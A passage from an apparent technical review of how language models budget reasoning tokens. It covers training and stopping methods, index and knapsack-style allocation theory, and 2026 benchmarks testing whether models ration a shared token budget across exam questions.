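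De Sabbata and colleagues had each of three language models write four pieces of working for every question in sets covering science, common sense, school mathematics and logic. They kept the correct piece with the highest reward, trained that model on it and repeated the process. The trained models wrote 20.1 to 27.3 per cent fewer tokens than models trained with STaR, a similar method that selects working only for correctness, and were similarly accurate. They wrote 35.6 to 37.4 per cent fewer tokens than models that saw only a few worked examples in the prompt.

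A model could save as much by writing less on every question, so these averages do not show that the models learned to match their effort to the question. De Sabbata and colleagues therefore separated the questions that one of the models could answer without any working from those it could not. All the methods they compared, including plain prompting, produced shorter working on the easy questions. Part of this difference came from the examples in the prompts, which the researchers had chosen so that harder questions had longer working.

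*CODA* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle that a model should stop when one more token would no longer raise its chance of being right by enough to justify the extra computation. During training, the model attempts each question 16 times, and the method uses the share of correct attempts to measure difficulty. Longer answers receive less reward when more than three quarters of the attempts are correct, and longer correct answers receive more when fewer than one quarter are.

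Wu and colleagues compared CODA with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness. Across eight benchmarks, their 8-billion-parameter model used 16 per cent fewer tokens with CODA, and its average accuracy was 65.6 per cent, compared with 65.5 under ordinary training. It used 75 and 62 per cent fewer tokens on two sets of elementary word problems, but only 1 and 2 per cent fewer on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. A method that penalized length on every question saved more tokens overall, but its accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 25.4 per cent, compared with 29.6 for CODA.

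That drop alone does not make the uniform penalty a mistake. If every token really should carry the same penalty, some correct answers use more tokens than they are worth, and a system should give them up. CODA's reward in effect lowers the penalty per token on hard questions. This is sensible for a developer who cares especially about those questions, but it does not maximize the reward minus a constant penalty per token.

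De Sabbata and colleagues' method and CODA can estimate the benefit of computation only during training, because the first needs the correct answer and the second needs 16 graded attempts. The trained model has neither when it is given a new question, and it outputs only the next token of its working or its answer. By the definition used here, both methods therefore produce budgeting rules, even though reasoning about the value of computation helped to create them. A user who wants to spend less on tokens would have to retrain the model or control the length of its output in some other way.

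None of the three methods teaches a model to give up. In Kassenaar and colleagues' method and in CODA, a wrong answer earns no reward whatever its length, so a model loses nothing by spending 10,000 tokens on a problem it cannot solve. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, a model trained with CODA learns nothing from that question. De Sabbata and colleagues select only among correct worked solutions. Yet in the example with easy, hard and unsolvable problems, the decision with the most computation at stake was whether to continue after 100 tokens without success. Wu and colleagues motivate their approach by assuming that extra computation helps at least as much on harder questions as on easier ones, although they note that the method does not depend on this. The assumption fails for unsolvable questions, which are the hardest but gain nothing from more tokens.

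### Stopping on signals from the work itself

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) deals with unsolvable problems directly. Its method leaves the language model unchanged and monitors a signal while the model reasons, such as the model's confidence in the answer it would give if it stopped. Reasoning ends when the signal reaches an upper threshold, because the answer is probably right, or falls to a lower one, because the model seems unlikely to solve the problem. The lower threshold rises as the model uses more tokens, so the model can continue only if its confidence grows quickly enough.

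The user specifies an acceptable error rate instead of how much weight to give computation. The method then tries different thresholds on validation problems with known answers and keeps the most efficient ones that meet the target. It also adds a safety margin, because thresholds may do well on a few dozen problems by luck. In tests with 50 validation problems from past AIME competitions, thresholds chosen without the margin often exceeded the target error rate on new problems, while those chosen with it generally did not.

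Wang and colleagues varied the ratio of solvable to unsolvable problems to find out when the lower threshold matters. With three solvable problems for every unsolvable one, the upper threshold alone produced most of the savings. With equal numbers, or three unsolvable problems for every solvable one, many runs never reached the upper threshold and continued to the token limit. In these mixtures, adding the lower threshold gave similar accuracy with far fewer tokens.

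This is a more flexible version of the stored cutoff, but it is still a budgeting rule because it compares a signal with thresholds fixed in advance. When the validation problems needed less reasoning than the test problems, the lower threshold did not reliably meet its error target, since its schedule depends on how long reasoning usually takes. The upper threshold was much less affected. Switching between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, in either direction, did not push errors above the target as long as the method used its safety margin. A rule with good signals can therefore withstand some changes in its problems without estimating the benefit of more computation.

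### Index rules

When a system has several unfinished attempts at a problem, it must decide which one to continue as well as when to stop. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman studied a simple version, which he called Pandora's problem. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a known cost to open. The searcher can open as many as seem worthwhile but keeps only the best prize.

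The best strategy is an index rule. It gives each box a score that depends on that box alone, always opens the box with the highest score, and stops when the best prize so far exceeds every remaining score. The score *g* is the prize already in hand that would make opening the box just break even:

E[max(R − g, 0)] = cost of opening.

If the prize is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, and opening the box takes *t* tokens at price λ, this gives p(1 − g) = λt, or

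g = 1 − λt/p.

Suppose that attempt A has a 0.8 chance of success and would take computation valued at 0.40 to complete, while attempt B has a 0.3 chance and would take computation valued at 0.06. A has the higher one-step value, 0.40 compared with 0.24, but B has the higher index, 0.80 compared with 0.50, and should come first. Trying B and then A if B fails is worth 0.24 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.52, while the opposite order is worth 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.448. B takes so little computation that it makes sense to find out whether it works before starting A. The index gives the better order without any calculation over sequences of attempts, but only because the attempts are independent. Index rules can fail when the parts of a task affect one another.

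*Re-FORC* (Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language models. Because *p* isn't known in advance, the researchers trained a small add-on network to predict it from the language model's internal activations partway through the working. The network estimates the chance of a correct answer after 0, 512, 1,024 and so on up to 8,192 more tokens. To get training data, the researchers cut off the working on mathematics problems at regular intervals and sampled answers from each point.

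At run time, the system finds the number of further tokens that gives the highest index at the current price. It continues if that index exceeds the expected reward from the best answer so far, and it makes a new forecast after each stretch of working. Because it looks up to 8,192 tokens ahead, it can continue through a stretch that brings no immediate gain, where a system using a one-step estimate would stop. The forecast does not depend on the price, so a user can change the price without retraining. Re-FORC therefore reasons explicitly about the value of computation, unlike the methods above. A user can express a similar preference between cost and accuracy by choosing a low or high effort level, but that setting does not itself forecast what more thinking would achieve on the problem.

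Zabounidis and colleagues tested Re-FORC on four sets of mathematics problems, using versions of the Qwen3 model with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On the 4-billion-parameter model, Re-FORC used 26 per cent fewer tokens on average than fixed cutoffs at the same accuracy. When it could also choose among the three models, its highest accuracy was 1.7 percentage points above that of the largest model alone. Switching between unfinished attempts helped only when the budget exceeded about 25,000 tokens per problem; with less, Re-FORC did better to complete each attempt before deciding whether to start another.

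DeepConf is a more relevant comparison here than fixed cutoffs because its budgeting rule responds to the work. It stops when the model's confidence over its latest 512 tokens falls below a threshold. Re-FORC used 21 per cent fewer tokens than DeepConf at the same accuracy on the middle-sized model. But Re-FORC uses a network trained for the purpose, while DeepConf relies on a ready-made signal, and this may account for much of the difference. A fairer test would be to train a second network on the same activations to output only "continue" or "stop", then compare it with Re-FORC's network at compute penalties not used to train either one.

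The forecaster is sometimes overconfident, which leads the system to keep working on attempts it should abandon. Under the formula for the index, if the forecaster overstates every chance of success by a quarter, the system behaves as if each token cost a fifth less than it does. Zabounidis and colleagues report that longer training on more data reduces the overconfidence but does not remove it.

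## Dividing one budget among several problems

When several problems share a fixed budget of computation, each token used on one problem has an opportunity cost, which is the value it would have had on the others. An exam with one time limit is a familiar example, and *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) uses that set-up to test language models.

Suppose the problems come in a fixed order, and the system learns the payoff *v* and the computation *t* of each problem when it reaches it. Let Wᵢ(b) be the best total payoff it can expect from problem *i* onwards with *b* units of budget left. Then

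Wᵢ(b) = E[ max { Wᵢ₊₁(b), vᵢ + Wᵢ₊₁(b − tᵢ) } ],

where the second option is open only if tᵢ ≤ b, and W is zero after the last problem. The system should take problem *i* if

vᵢ > Wᵢ₊₁(b) − Wᵢ₊₁(b − tᵢ).

The right-hand side is the opportunity cost, the amount by which the value of the later problems falls when the system has tᵢ fewer units for them. Tuisov gives a recursion of the same form, in which each step is a computation within a single decision rather than a whole problem. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) similarly treats dividing a language model's token budget as a version of the knapsack problem, which is to fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items.

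### Two problems and ten units

Suppose solving problem 1 gives a reward of 5 and takes 6 units of computation. Problem 2 is still unknown, but with probability *q* solving it will give a reward of 8 and take 10 units, and otherwise it will give a reward of 3 and take 4 units.

With 10 units, a system that takes problem 1 has 4 left, enough only for the small version of problem 2. Its expected value is 5 + 3(1 − *q*) = 8 − 3*q*. A system that skips problem 1 has enough for either version of problem 2, and its expected value is 8*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + 5*q*. Skipping is better when *q* exceeds 0.625. With 16 units, the system has enough for problem 1 and either version of problem 2, so it should always take problem 1.

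The table shows how the opportunity cost of problem 1 depends on the budget.

| Units left | Opportunity cost | Value at q = 0.7 | Best choice at q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 9 | 3(1 − q) | 0.9 | Take |
| 10 to 15 | 8q | 5.6 | Skip |
| 16 or more | 0 | 0 | Take |

As the remaining budget grows, the best choice changes from taking problem 1 to skipping it, then back to taking it, so a rule with a single budget threshold gets some cases wrong.

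Picking the problem with the highest reward per unit also fails. Problem 1 yields about 0.83 per unit, while problem 2 yields 0.80 or 0.75, so this rule picks problem 1 whatever *q* is. At *q* = 0.7 with 10 units, it averages 5.9, while skipping averages 6.5.

Giving the system an internal penalty for each unit it uses would not help either. If problem 2 is certain to be the large version, the best use of 10 units is to skip problem 1 and earn 8 on problem 2. But problem 2 is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 0.80 per unit, and any penalty that low makes problem 1 worthwhile too. The system would then take problem 1 and have too few units left for problem 2.

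### When one internal price is enough

Choosing problems by their payoff per unit of computation can go wrong when single problems are large relative to the budget. Suppose a system sees several problems at once and takes them in order of payoff per unit until the next one does not fit. Its total payoff falls short of the best possible selection's by less than the payoff of the problem that did not fit. With two problems, this loss can be most of the total, but with a thousand similar ones it is at most about a thousandth.

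The payoff per unit of computation at which the system stops is its threshold. The system takes problems that yield more per unit and rejects those that yield less. If it can also choose how much computation to give each problem, and each has diminishing returns, it should keep working on a problem until the gain from one more unit falls to the threshold. Economists call this threshold a shadow price because nobody charges it. It measures how much the total payoff would rise if the budget were one unit larger.

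When problems arrive one at a time, the system has to accept or reject each before seeing the rest. If they come from a stable, known distribution, a designer can still work out beforehand how much value per unit of computation a problem must offer to be accepted. Arlotto and Gurvich (2017), in *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem*, bounded the loss in a simple case. An employer interviews *n* candidates in turn, may hire up to *k* of them, and must decide on each one immediately. The candidates' abilities come from a known distribution with finitely many values, and every hire uses one unit of the budget. The loss is measured against an employer who sees all *n* candidates before choosing.

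For mid-range budgets, the best policy that ignores how much budget remains loses an amount of payoff that grows like √*n*, where *n* is the number of problems. The total payoff grows in proportion to *n*, so the share lost shrinks like 1/√*n* and falls to a tenth when there are a hundred times as many problems. Most of the loss occurs because a chance run of good candidates uses up the budget too soon.

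Arlotto and Gurvich's better policy is still a budgeting rule, but it adapts to what has happened so far by using one more cue, the remaining budget divided by the number of candidates still to come. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2 and 1, all equally likely. The policy always accepts a 3. It accepts a 2 if the budget covers at least half of the remaining candidates, and a 1 if it covers at least five sixths. Its total loss stays below a constant however large *n* and *k* are, although the constant is larger when one of the payoffs is rare.

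Arlotto and Xie (2018), in *Logarithmic Regret in the Dynamic and Stochastic Knapsack Problem with Equal Rewards*, studied problems that all pay the same but differ in size. Their policy sets a maximum size so that, on average, it spreads the remaining budget evenly over the remaining problems. If sizes are uniform between 0 and 1, *x* units are left and *m* problems are still to come, the limit is

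h = √(2x/m).

With 8 units for 100 problems, the system accepts any problem that needs at most 0.4 units. If it has 4 units left halfway through, the limit is still 0.4. If it has only 2.25 left at that point, the limit falls to 0.3. When each problem is worth 1, this raises the minimum value the system accepts per unit of computation from 2.5 to 3.33. For a broad class of size distributions, the loss compared with knowing all the sizes in advance grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of problems.

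Updating the price matters less when the budget is generous. *Constant Regret Re-solving Heuristics for Price-based Revenue Management* (2020) considers a seller with a fixed stock. If stock is limited, a seller who never changes the price typically loses an amount on the order of √T over T periods, while one who recalculates it as stock runs down loses only a constant amount. If the seller has more stock than they would want to sell, the loss is constant under both methods.

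### When the price has to change

These results assume that the designer knows the mixture of problems and how many will arrive. If the mixture changes, a fixed rule can lose a share of the payoff that does not shrink as the number of problems grows.

With payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 again and a budget that covers half of the problems, a fixed rule should accept every 3 and half of the 2s if all three payoffs are equally common. If half of the problems instead pay 3 and a quarter pay 2, that rule uses 0.625 units per problem, so the budget runs out after 80 per cent of them. The rule then earns 1.4 per problem on average, about 7 per cent less than the 1.5 from accepting only 3s. This percentage loss is the same for a hundred problems as for a million.

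A rule that tracks the remaining budget avoids most of this loss over a long sequence. It stops accepting 2s whenever the budget covers less than half of the remaining problems, so it corrects its use of the budget without detecting that the mixture has changed.

Tracking requires knowing how many problems remain. Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar (2022), in *Online Resource Allocation under Horizon Uncertainty*, examined what happens without that knowledge. Suppose each request yields a reward equal to the square root of the share of the budget spent on it. If 100 requests are coming, the best plan spends a hundredth of the budget on each, for a total reward of 10. If only one is coming, the best plan spends everything on it, for a reward of 1. A system that plans for 100 requests but gets only one receives 0.1, and a system that spends everything on the first request but gets 99 more receives 1.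 Either mistake yields a tenth of the best possible reward. Planning for ten requests yields about 32 per cent of the best possible reward in both cases.

Balseiro and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a constant share of the best possible payoff as uncertainty about the number of requests grows. If that number may lie anywhere between τ₁ and τ₂, the share a method can guarantee falls roughly like 1/ln(τ₂/τ₁). This holds even when all the requests are identical and the system knows exactly what they are. If the system plans for a single guess at the number, the guaranteed share can fall much faster, like 1/√(τ₂/τ₁).

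Explicit reasoning about the value of computation does not remove this limit, because the system lacks information that reasoning cannot supply. A fairly simple method comes close to the limit by following a preset spending schedule, raising the internal price when spending runs ahead of it and lowering the price when spending falls behind.

A service that answers questions in batches has the advantage of seeing all the questions before it divides the budget. In *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate a new price for every batch. They found that a language model's accuracy on a problem stays near zero until the model has a minimum number of tokens, then rises steeply and levels off. Their method uses a small predictor to estimate this minimum for each question, then searches for the price at which the allocations add up to the budget. A question gets no tokens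 if its estimated benefit is less than the value of the tokens it would use at that price.

Wan and colleagues tested this on sets of 500 mathematics questions. On a mostly easy set, with an average of 256 tokens per question, their method answered 33.0 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 9.0 per cent for an equal split of the budget. A split in proportion to predicted need scored only 1.8 per cent, because it gave almost every question too few tokens. With 2,048 tokens per question, all three methods scored 49.0 per cent.

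They also tried a much cruder rule. When the budget is well below the predicted need, it drops the half of the questions with the longest predicted solutions and divides the tokens among the rest. On the mostly easy set with 256 tokens per question, it scored 31.6 per cent, nearly as much as the full method. Most of the benefit on easy sets thus came from giving up on some questions, which does not require calculating how much an extra token is worth. Dropping a fixed half worked less well on a mostly hard set, where the rule scored 4.0 per cent, compared with 6.2 for the full method and 1.0 for equal division.

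### Uncertain costs and an order fixed in advance

So far the system has known or estimated how long a problem would take before accepting it. Often it finds out only by doing the work. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008) asked in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* how much a system gains by revising its plan after seeing how long each job took. In their model, each job has a known payoff and a random running time with a known distribution. The system cannot cancel a job after starting it, and a job that overruns the budget earns nothing and ends the process.

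One of their examples has a budget of 1 and three jobs worth 1 each. Job 1 is equally likely to take 0.2 or 0.6, job 2 always takes 0.8, and job 3 is equally likely to take 0.4 or 0.9. The best fixed order is 1, 2, 3. Job 2 just fits if job 1 takes 0.2 but overruns the budget if job 1 takes 0.6, so the average value is 1.5. An adaptive system would switch to job 3 after a slow job 1, which gives it an even chance of finishing a second job and raises the average to 1.75.

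Dean and colleagues proved that, for any set of jobs, some fixed order achieves at least a quarter of the value that the best adaptive policy achieves, up from a seventh in an earlier version of their work. The order is easy to find by ranking jobs by value per unit of average running time, after reducing the value of any job that might exceed the whole budget by itself and capping running times at the budget. However, if a single job is valuable enough compared with the rest, the policy runs only that job. Without this exception, the ranking can fail badly. A job worth 0.02 that uses a hundredth of the budget ranks above a job worth 1 that uses all of it, but running the small job first leaves too little for the large one.

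The proof limits how much an adaptive policy can earn. As before, any running time longer than the whole budget counts as one budget. The jobs before the overrun use at most one budget in total, and the job that overruns adds at most one more. Because the system chooses each job before learning its running time, the average running times of the jobs it attempts also add up, in expectation, to at most two budgets. Even the best adaptive policy therefore earns no more than a system could earn with twice the budget if every job took exactly its average time. A fixed order can earn a constant fraction of that amount.

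A fixed order is guaranteed to earn at least a quarter of the adaptive payoff, and it often earns more. In the three-job example it earns 86 per cent. When running times follow exponential distributions, a job's expected remaining time does not depend on how long it has already run, and ranking by payoff per unit of average time is optimal. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, constructed cases in which the best adaptive policy earns 1.37 times as much as the best fixed order, up from 1.25 in the original paper. In the worst case, a fixed order therefore earns between 25 and 73 per cent of the adaptive payoff, so a designer who will accept a loss of only 5 per cent cannot rely on a fixed order.

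Barak and Talgam-Cohen also showed that a fixed number of checks on the remaining budget, however many jobs there are, is enough to guarantee almost a third of the best adaptive payoff. Among fully adaptive methods that run in reasonable time, Dean and colleagues' guaranteed nearly a third, and later researchers raised this to three eighths and then to nearly half. If an overrun forfeits everything earned so far, the guarantee for a fixed plan falls to 1/8.47, or about 12 per cent. In that version, a single check can raise the payoff by as much as 69 per cent over the best plan without one.

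A program that adapts to running times need not be complicated. Dean and colleagues describe a set of jobs of two types, A and B, for which the best policy's decision tree has at least 184,756 endpoints when there are 20 jobs. But while jobs of both types remain, the policy is to run one of type A if the remaining budget is odd and one of type B if it is even.

### Where a fixed order has no guarantee

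The guarantee disappears if the system can abandon jobs, as a language model can. Dean and colleagues give an example with *n* jobs worth 1 each. Each job has an even chance of finishing at once and otherwise takes longer than the whole budget. A system that cannot cancel jobs gets a total value of 1 on average before it gets stuck. A system that can cancel needs only a fixed cutoff to do better. If it cancels every job that does not finish immediately, it gets *n*/2 on average, or 50 with 100 jobs.

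Upfront charges cause a different failure. *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies* (Barak, Berlin and colleagues, 2025) studies jobs that each have a charge as well as an uncertain running time, as when a system pays a fee to call an outside tool. The system pays the charge even if the job overruns the budget. In one example, every job has a reward of 2 and a charge of 1.99. Each job usually uses a small part of the budget, but has a 1 per cent chance of using a large amount that just fits if all the earlier jobs were short.

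A system that runs 100 of these jobs in order and stops after the first long one earns about 0.63 on average. If it must continue down the list, it risks a penalty of 1.99 for a job that no longer fits, so the best fixed list has only one job and earns 0.01. Barak and colleagues can make the ratio between these two earnings as large as they like by shrinking the profit on each job. Fixed lists can fail this way even when no job takes more than half the budget.

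Let α be the largest ratio of a job's charge to its expected profit when it has the whole budget to itself. In the worst case, the best adaptive policy earns about α times as much as a fixed list. If the system can stop early, the factor falls to about √α. If it can also skip a job when the remaining budget is below that job's threshold, it always earns at least a constant fraction of what the best adaptive policy earns. This policy is still a compact rule, since it needs only one order and one threshold per job.

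Finding good thresholds, however, requires detailed knowledge of the running times. Barak and colleagues construct two types of job with the same payoff, charge and average running time. A good job takes no time in 98 per cent of cases and otherwise uses the whole budget. A bad job usually takes 1 per cent of the budget, but in slightly more than 1 per cent of cases it uses the whole budget. If the system starts with a bad job, no further job is worth its charge, because a long job will overrun if the budget has shrunk even slightly. Given enough good jobs, a system that can recognize them earns about 1, while one that picks a bad job first earns 0.02. A system that knew only the averages and the chance that each job fits the current budget could not distinguish the two types. Adding any fixed number of other summary statistics, such as the variance, does not solve the problem in general.

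Switching between jobs can also use up the budget. Bansal and Nagarajan (2013), in *On the Adaptivity Gap of Stochastic Orienteering*, considered jobs in different places, with travel and work drawing on the same total time B. Earlier researchers had conjectured that a fixed route would always earn a constant share of the best adaptive payoff. Bansal and Nagarajan disproved this with cases in which the adaptive advantage grows at least as fast as √(log log B). That expression grows extremely slowly, reaching only about 2 for a budget of a million units (with base-2 logarithms), so the result matters more for the theory than for budgets of practical size.

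### A few large and unfamiliar problems

Whether a simple rule is enough depends mostly on how large the problems are relative to the budget. When they are small, differences in their running times tend to average out, and a new budget mainly changes how much benefit per unit of computation a problem must offer to be accepted. A rule can update that threshold from the remaining budget and the number of problems left. When the problems are large, accepting one can leave too little computation for a better one later, and a job that runs unexpectedly long can use up what was planned for the others. But if the same few problems appear every time, the system can still memorize the right choice for each remaining budget during training.

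Storage becomes impractical when each set of large problems is new. Suppose an exam has ten questions, each with one of ten payoffs and one of ten sizes, all visible at the start. There are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible exams. For any one of them, with a budget of 100 units, the recursion needs only about 1,000 entries, one for each combination of question and remaining budget. If a question takes longer than expected, the system can look up the entry for the budget it has left. A short program that compares each question with the other uses of the budget can therefore replace a table of every possible exam.

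A network might still learn a good enough approximation that takes less computation, such as ranking questions by payoff per unit of computation and making an exception for very large ones. An ordinary program would fill in the recursion's 1,000 entries almost instantly, but a language model that wrote them out at ten tokens each would use 10,000 tokens before starting on the first question.

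## How language models divide a shared budget

In 2026, several research groups tested whether language models ration a limited budget sensibly, for instance by favouring questions worth many points per token. Most of the models did not, although some could when the task was abstract enough or researchers had trained them for it.

### Exams under one token limit

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* tested seven reasoning models on exams of 5, 10 or 20 competition mathematics questions. Five were smaller models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3 family and a family derived from DeepSeek-R1. The other two were DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. At the start, each model saw all the questions, their point values and the total number of tokens it could use for its working. It could take the questions in any order, skip some and return to others. It gave its final answers in a separate step that did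 not count towards the limit.

The researchers split the working by question, using the question labels in it. The table gives rank correlations, averaged over the seven models. A value of 1 means two rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other.

| Correlation between | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens spent and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
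| Tokens spent and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Tokens spent and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Order of work and position in the exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Order of work and point value | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

The models spent fewer tokens on later questions, and this pattern grew stronger as more questions shared the budget. A question's point value had almost no effect on when a model worked on it or for how long. Models varied in how closely they followed the given order, from 0.40 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.91 for DeepSeek-V4 Flash.

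The falling correlation with difficulty is, on its own, weak evidence for the researchers' interpretation that models react to hard questions while working on them and do not plan for them. Every question in these exams was worth the same number of points, so a good allocator would also skip the hardest questions as the budget tightened, and its correlation would fall too. The results on position and point value are stronger evidence, because a good allocator would favour valuable questions and has no reason to favour early ones.

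The five smaller models did substantial work on 80 per cent of the questions in the shortest exams but only 40 per cent in the longest. DeepSeek-V4 Flash reached 23 per cent of the questions in the longest exams and Pro reached 29 per cent. When the budget cannot cover every question, attempting fewer is sensible if the model chooses them well.

To check each model's choice of questions, the researchers had it solve every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. They scored each question by dividing its points by the tokens used, with a score of zero if the answer was wrong. They then compared the questions a model had worked on in a ten-question exam with the same number of questions that scored highest on this measure. The overlap was 59 per cent, exactly what random choice would give, while the overlap with the earliest questions in the exam was 76 per cent. About a third of all tokens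 went to questions that the same model had failed even with the 40,960-token budget.

The measure of value per token is noisy because it relies on a single attempt under a generous limit, and noise would pull the overlap towards chance even for a model that chooses well. Rearranging the exams gave a more direct test. When easier questions carried more points and came first, following the given order was close to the best plan. When the researchers put the hard, low-value questions first instead, the two DeepSeek-V4 models mostly kept to the order, and their scores fell by 16 to 19 percentage points. The smaller models' average scores changed by less than three points in either direction. The largest Qwen3 model tended to work from the back of these exams, and its score did not fall.

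Asking the models to plan had a limited effect. One version of the prompt told the model that questions differ in difficulty and in how much reasoning they need, and asked it to plan its token use. In the longest exams, this raised the smaller models' coverage from 40 to 54 per cent. But they followed the given order almost as closely as before, and the correlation between the tokens used on a question and its point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08. The instruction made the models spread their tokens more evenly without directing them to better questions. A hint that the model could skip questions raised coverage by less, and a hint to recheck answers did not raise it at all.

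The researchers also compared the shared budget with an equal split, in which the model solved each question separately with an equal share of the tokens. With 5 questions, the models scored 2.6 percentage points higher when they divided the budget themselves. They scored 0.4 points lower with 10 questions and 5.0 points lower with 20, where all seven models did worse. Part of the difference may have nothing to do with allocation, because the other questions cannot distract a model that sees only one at a time. Still, an equal split requires no estimates, and it led to higher scores than the models' own allocations in long exams.

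The researchers repeated the test with four of the models, asking them to predict what short Python functions return. The limit of 3,000 tokens was enough for about three typical questions. The models worked through the questions almost exactly in the order given (correlation 0.99), and the effort they spent on a question was again unrelated to its points.

### Plans made in advance

A model that runs out of tokens halfway through an exam may have planned its budget badly or lost track of how much it had written. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) isolates the planning by having models allocate their budget before solving anything. It tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each model first attempted every problem separately, while the researchers recorded whether it succeeded and how many tokens it used. It then saw sets of about 30 problems, each worth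 one point, with a budget of half the tokens it had used on all the problems in the set. It had to list the problems it would attempt, in order, with a number of tokens for each. The problems covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and a broad range of expert knowledge.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta scored the plans against the recorded attempts under two rules. If allocations are advisory, each listed problem uses as many tokens as it did in the recorded attempt, and scoring stops when the next problem no longer fits in the budget. If allocations are binding, a problem earns its point only if the model solved it in the recorded attempt and the plan allots at least as many tokens as that attempt used. Under this rule, each problem uses up its full allocation whether or not it earns the point.

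The score places each plan on a scale between random choice and perfect knowledge:

efficiency = (V − V_random) / (V_oracle − V_random).

V is the number of points the plan earns, V_random is the average number earned when the problems are taken in random order, and V_oracle is the most a planner could earn if it knew every recorded result and token count. If random order earns 6 points and the perfect planner earns 12, a plan that earns 9 has an efficiency of 0.5, and one that earns 3 has an efficiency of −0.5. Efficiency has no fixed lower limit, because a small gap between random and perfect planning magnifies any shortfall.

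Averaged over the 30 configurations and four subject areas, efficiency was 0.10 with advisory allocations and −0.60 with binding ones. Under both rules, zero is the score of a random order run with advisory allocations, which requires no forecast of token counts, so the −0.60 does not mean that a model would have done better with random binding allocations. The plans missed half of the points a perfect planner would have earned under the advisory rule and 88 per cent under the binding one.

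Some plans were much better than the averages. In a single set of plans, GLM 5.1 with extended reasoning had an advisory efficiency of 0.93 on programming problems, which is close to perfect, but 0.32 on expert-knowledge questions. When its allocations were binding, its programming score fell to −0.29, because it could prioritize the programming problems but couldn't predict how many tokens they would take.

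Most models allocated too few tokens to the problems they chose. In plans for the half-size budget, 80 per cent of the chosen problems received fewer tokens than the model had originally used, typically about a quarter as many. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested how much this mattered by changing only the allocations and keeping the chosen problems, their order and the total budget the same. Across the 1,143 plans compared, efficiency was −0.57 when the models' own allocations were binding and 0.21 when they were advisory. Splitting the budget equally among the chosen problems raised the binding score to −0.13, closing 57 per cent of the gap. Giving each problem its recorded token count plus 20 per cent raised it to 0.12, closing 89 per cent.

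No planner would have the recorded counts in advance, so the last figure shows what very accurate forecasts might achieve. An equal split requires no estimates, and by this measure it did better than using the models' explicit estimates of computing needs. Estimating at run time helps only if the estimates are reasonably good.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta built new sets containing only problems that the model had already solved, and had ten configurations plan for them. Binding efficiency was still negative in 66 of 71 sets, so unsolvable problems were not the main cause. The models put the problem that needed less computation first in 61.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance, so their ordering reflected the relative amounts of computation only weakly.

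The binding rule may overstate the harm, because a model that knows its limit can write a shorter solution. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta told three models their own allocations and had them solve their chosen problems again. Accuracy rose from 14.3 to 16.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 8.4 to 13.3 for Kimi K2.5 and from 8.8 to 17.1 for GLM 5.1. Some of this gain may come from trying again. But the models stayed within their allocations on only 37, 6 and 16 per cent of the problems, so we can't tell from this experiment how they would do if the limits were enforced.

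A model could instead revise its plan as it goes. In a small trial, the same three models were told after each problem whether they had solved it and how much budget remained, and could then change their plans. Two of the three earned more points than with a fixed plan, and Gemini earned fewer. But replanning used three times as many tokens on average as solving, counting both what the models read and what they wrote. Kimi K2.5 wrote about twice as many tokens while replanning as the whole solving budget allowed. The trial did not count replanning tokens against the budget. If it had, a model that replanned after every problem would have had little or nothing left for solving.

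### Training on shared budgets

The models in these experiments had learned to reason before researchers gave them exams in which all the problems share one computation budget. *ROI-Reasoning* describes training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on such exams. The model sees all the problems at the start but must answer them in a fixed order and cannot return to an earlier one.

The researchers call this an ordered stochastic multiple-choice knapsack problem. It is "multiple-choice" because each problem offers several levels of effort, including none, and the model picks one. It is "stochastic" because the model learns how many tokens an attempt takes only by making it, and whether the answer is right only after the exam. Let r and c be the uncertain reward and token use of working on problem *i* at effort level *k*. In the notation used earlier for shared budgets, the best expected score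 from problem *i* onwards with *b* tokens left is

Wᵢ(b) = maxₖ E[ rᵢₖ + Wᵢ₊₁(b − cᵢₖ) ],

where an attempt that overruns the remaining budget ends the exam without earning anything more. Neither stage of the training calculates W. The aim is for the model to learn behaviour that approximates the best choice.

In the first stage, the model learns to write a tag before each answer. The tag either predicts the length of a correct solution (fewer than 256 tokens, between 256 and 512, or more than 512) or marks the problem as one the model will skip. To make the training examples, the researchers sampled the model's own solutions, kept correct ones and tagged them by length. If every sampled attempt at a problem failed, the training example showed the model skipping it. The second stage is reinforcement learning on exams of three problems that share a budget of 1,024 tokens. The model earns a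 point for each problem it answers correctly with a tag that matches the length of its solution.

Every test exam had one elementary word problem, one harder school-competition problem and one AIME problem, with a limit of either 1,024 or 512 tokens. The larger limit usually allows two full solutions. "Medium" exams mix the order of the problems, while "hard" exams use the same problems but put the AIME problem first. Before training, the model averaged 0.49 out of 3 on hard exams with 1,024 tokens and 0.15 with 512. After both stages of training, it averaged 1.12 and 0.93. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters and had no such training, averaged 0.87 and 0.49.

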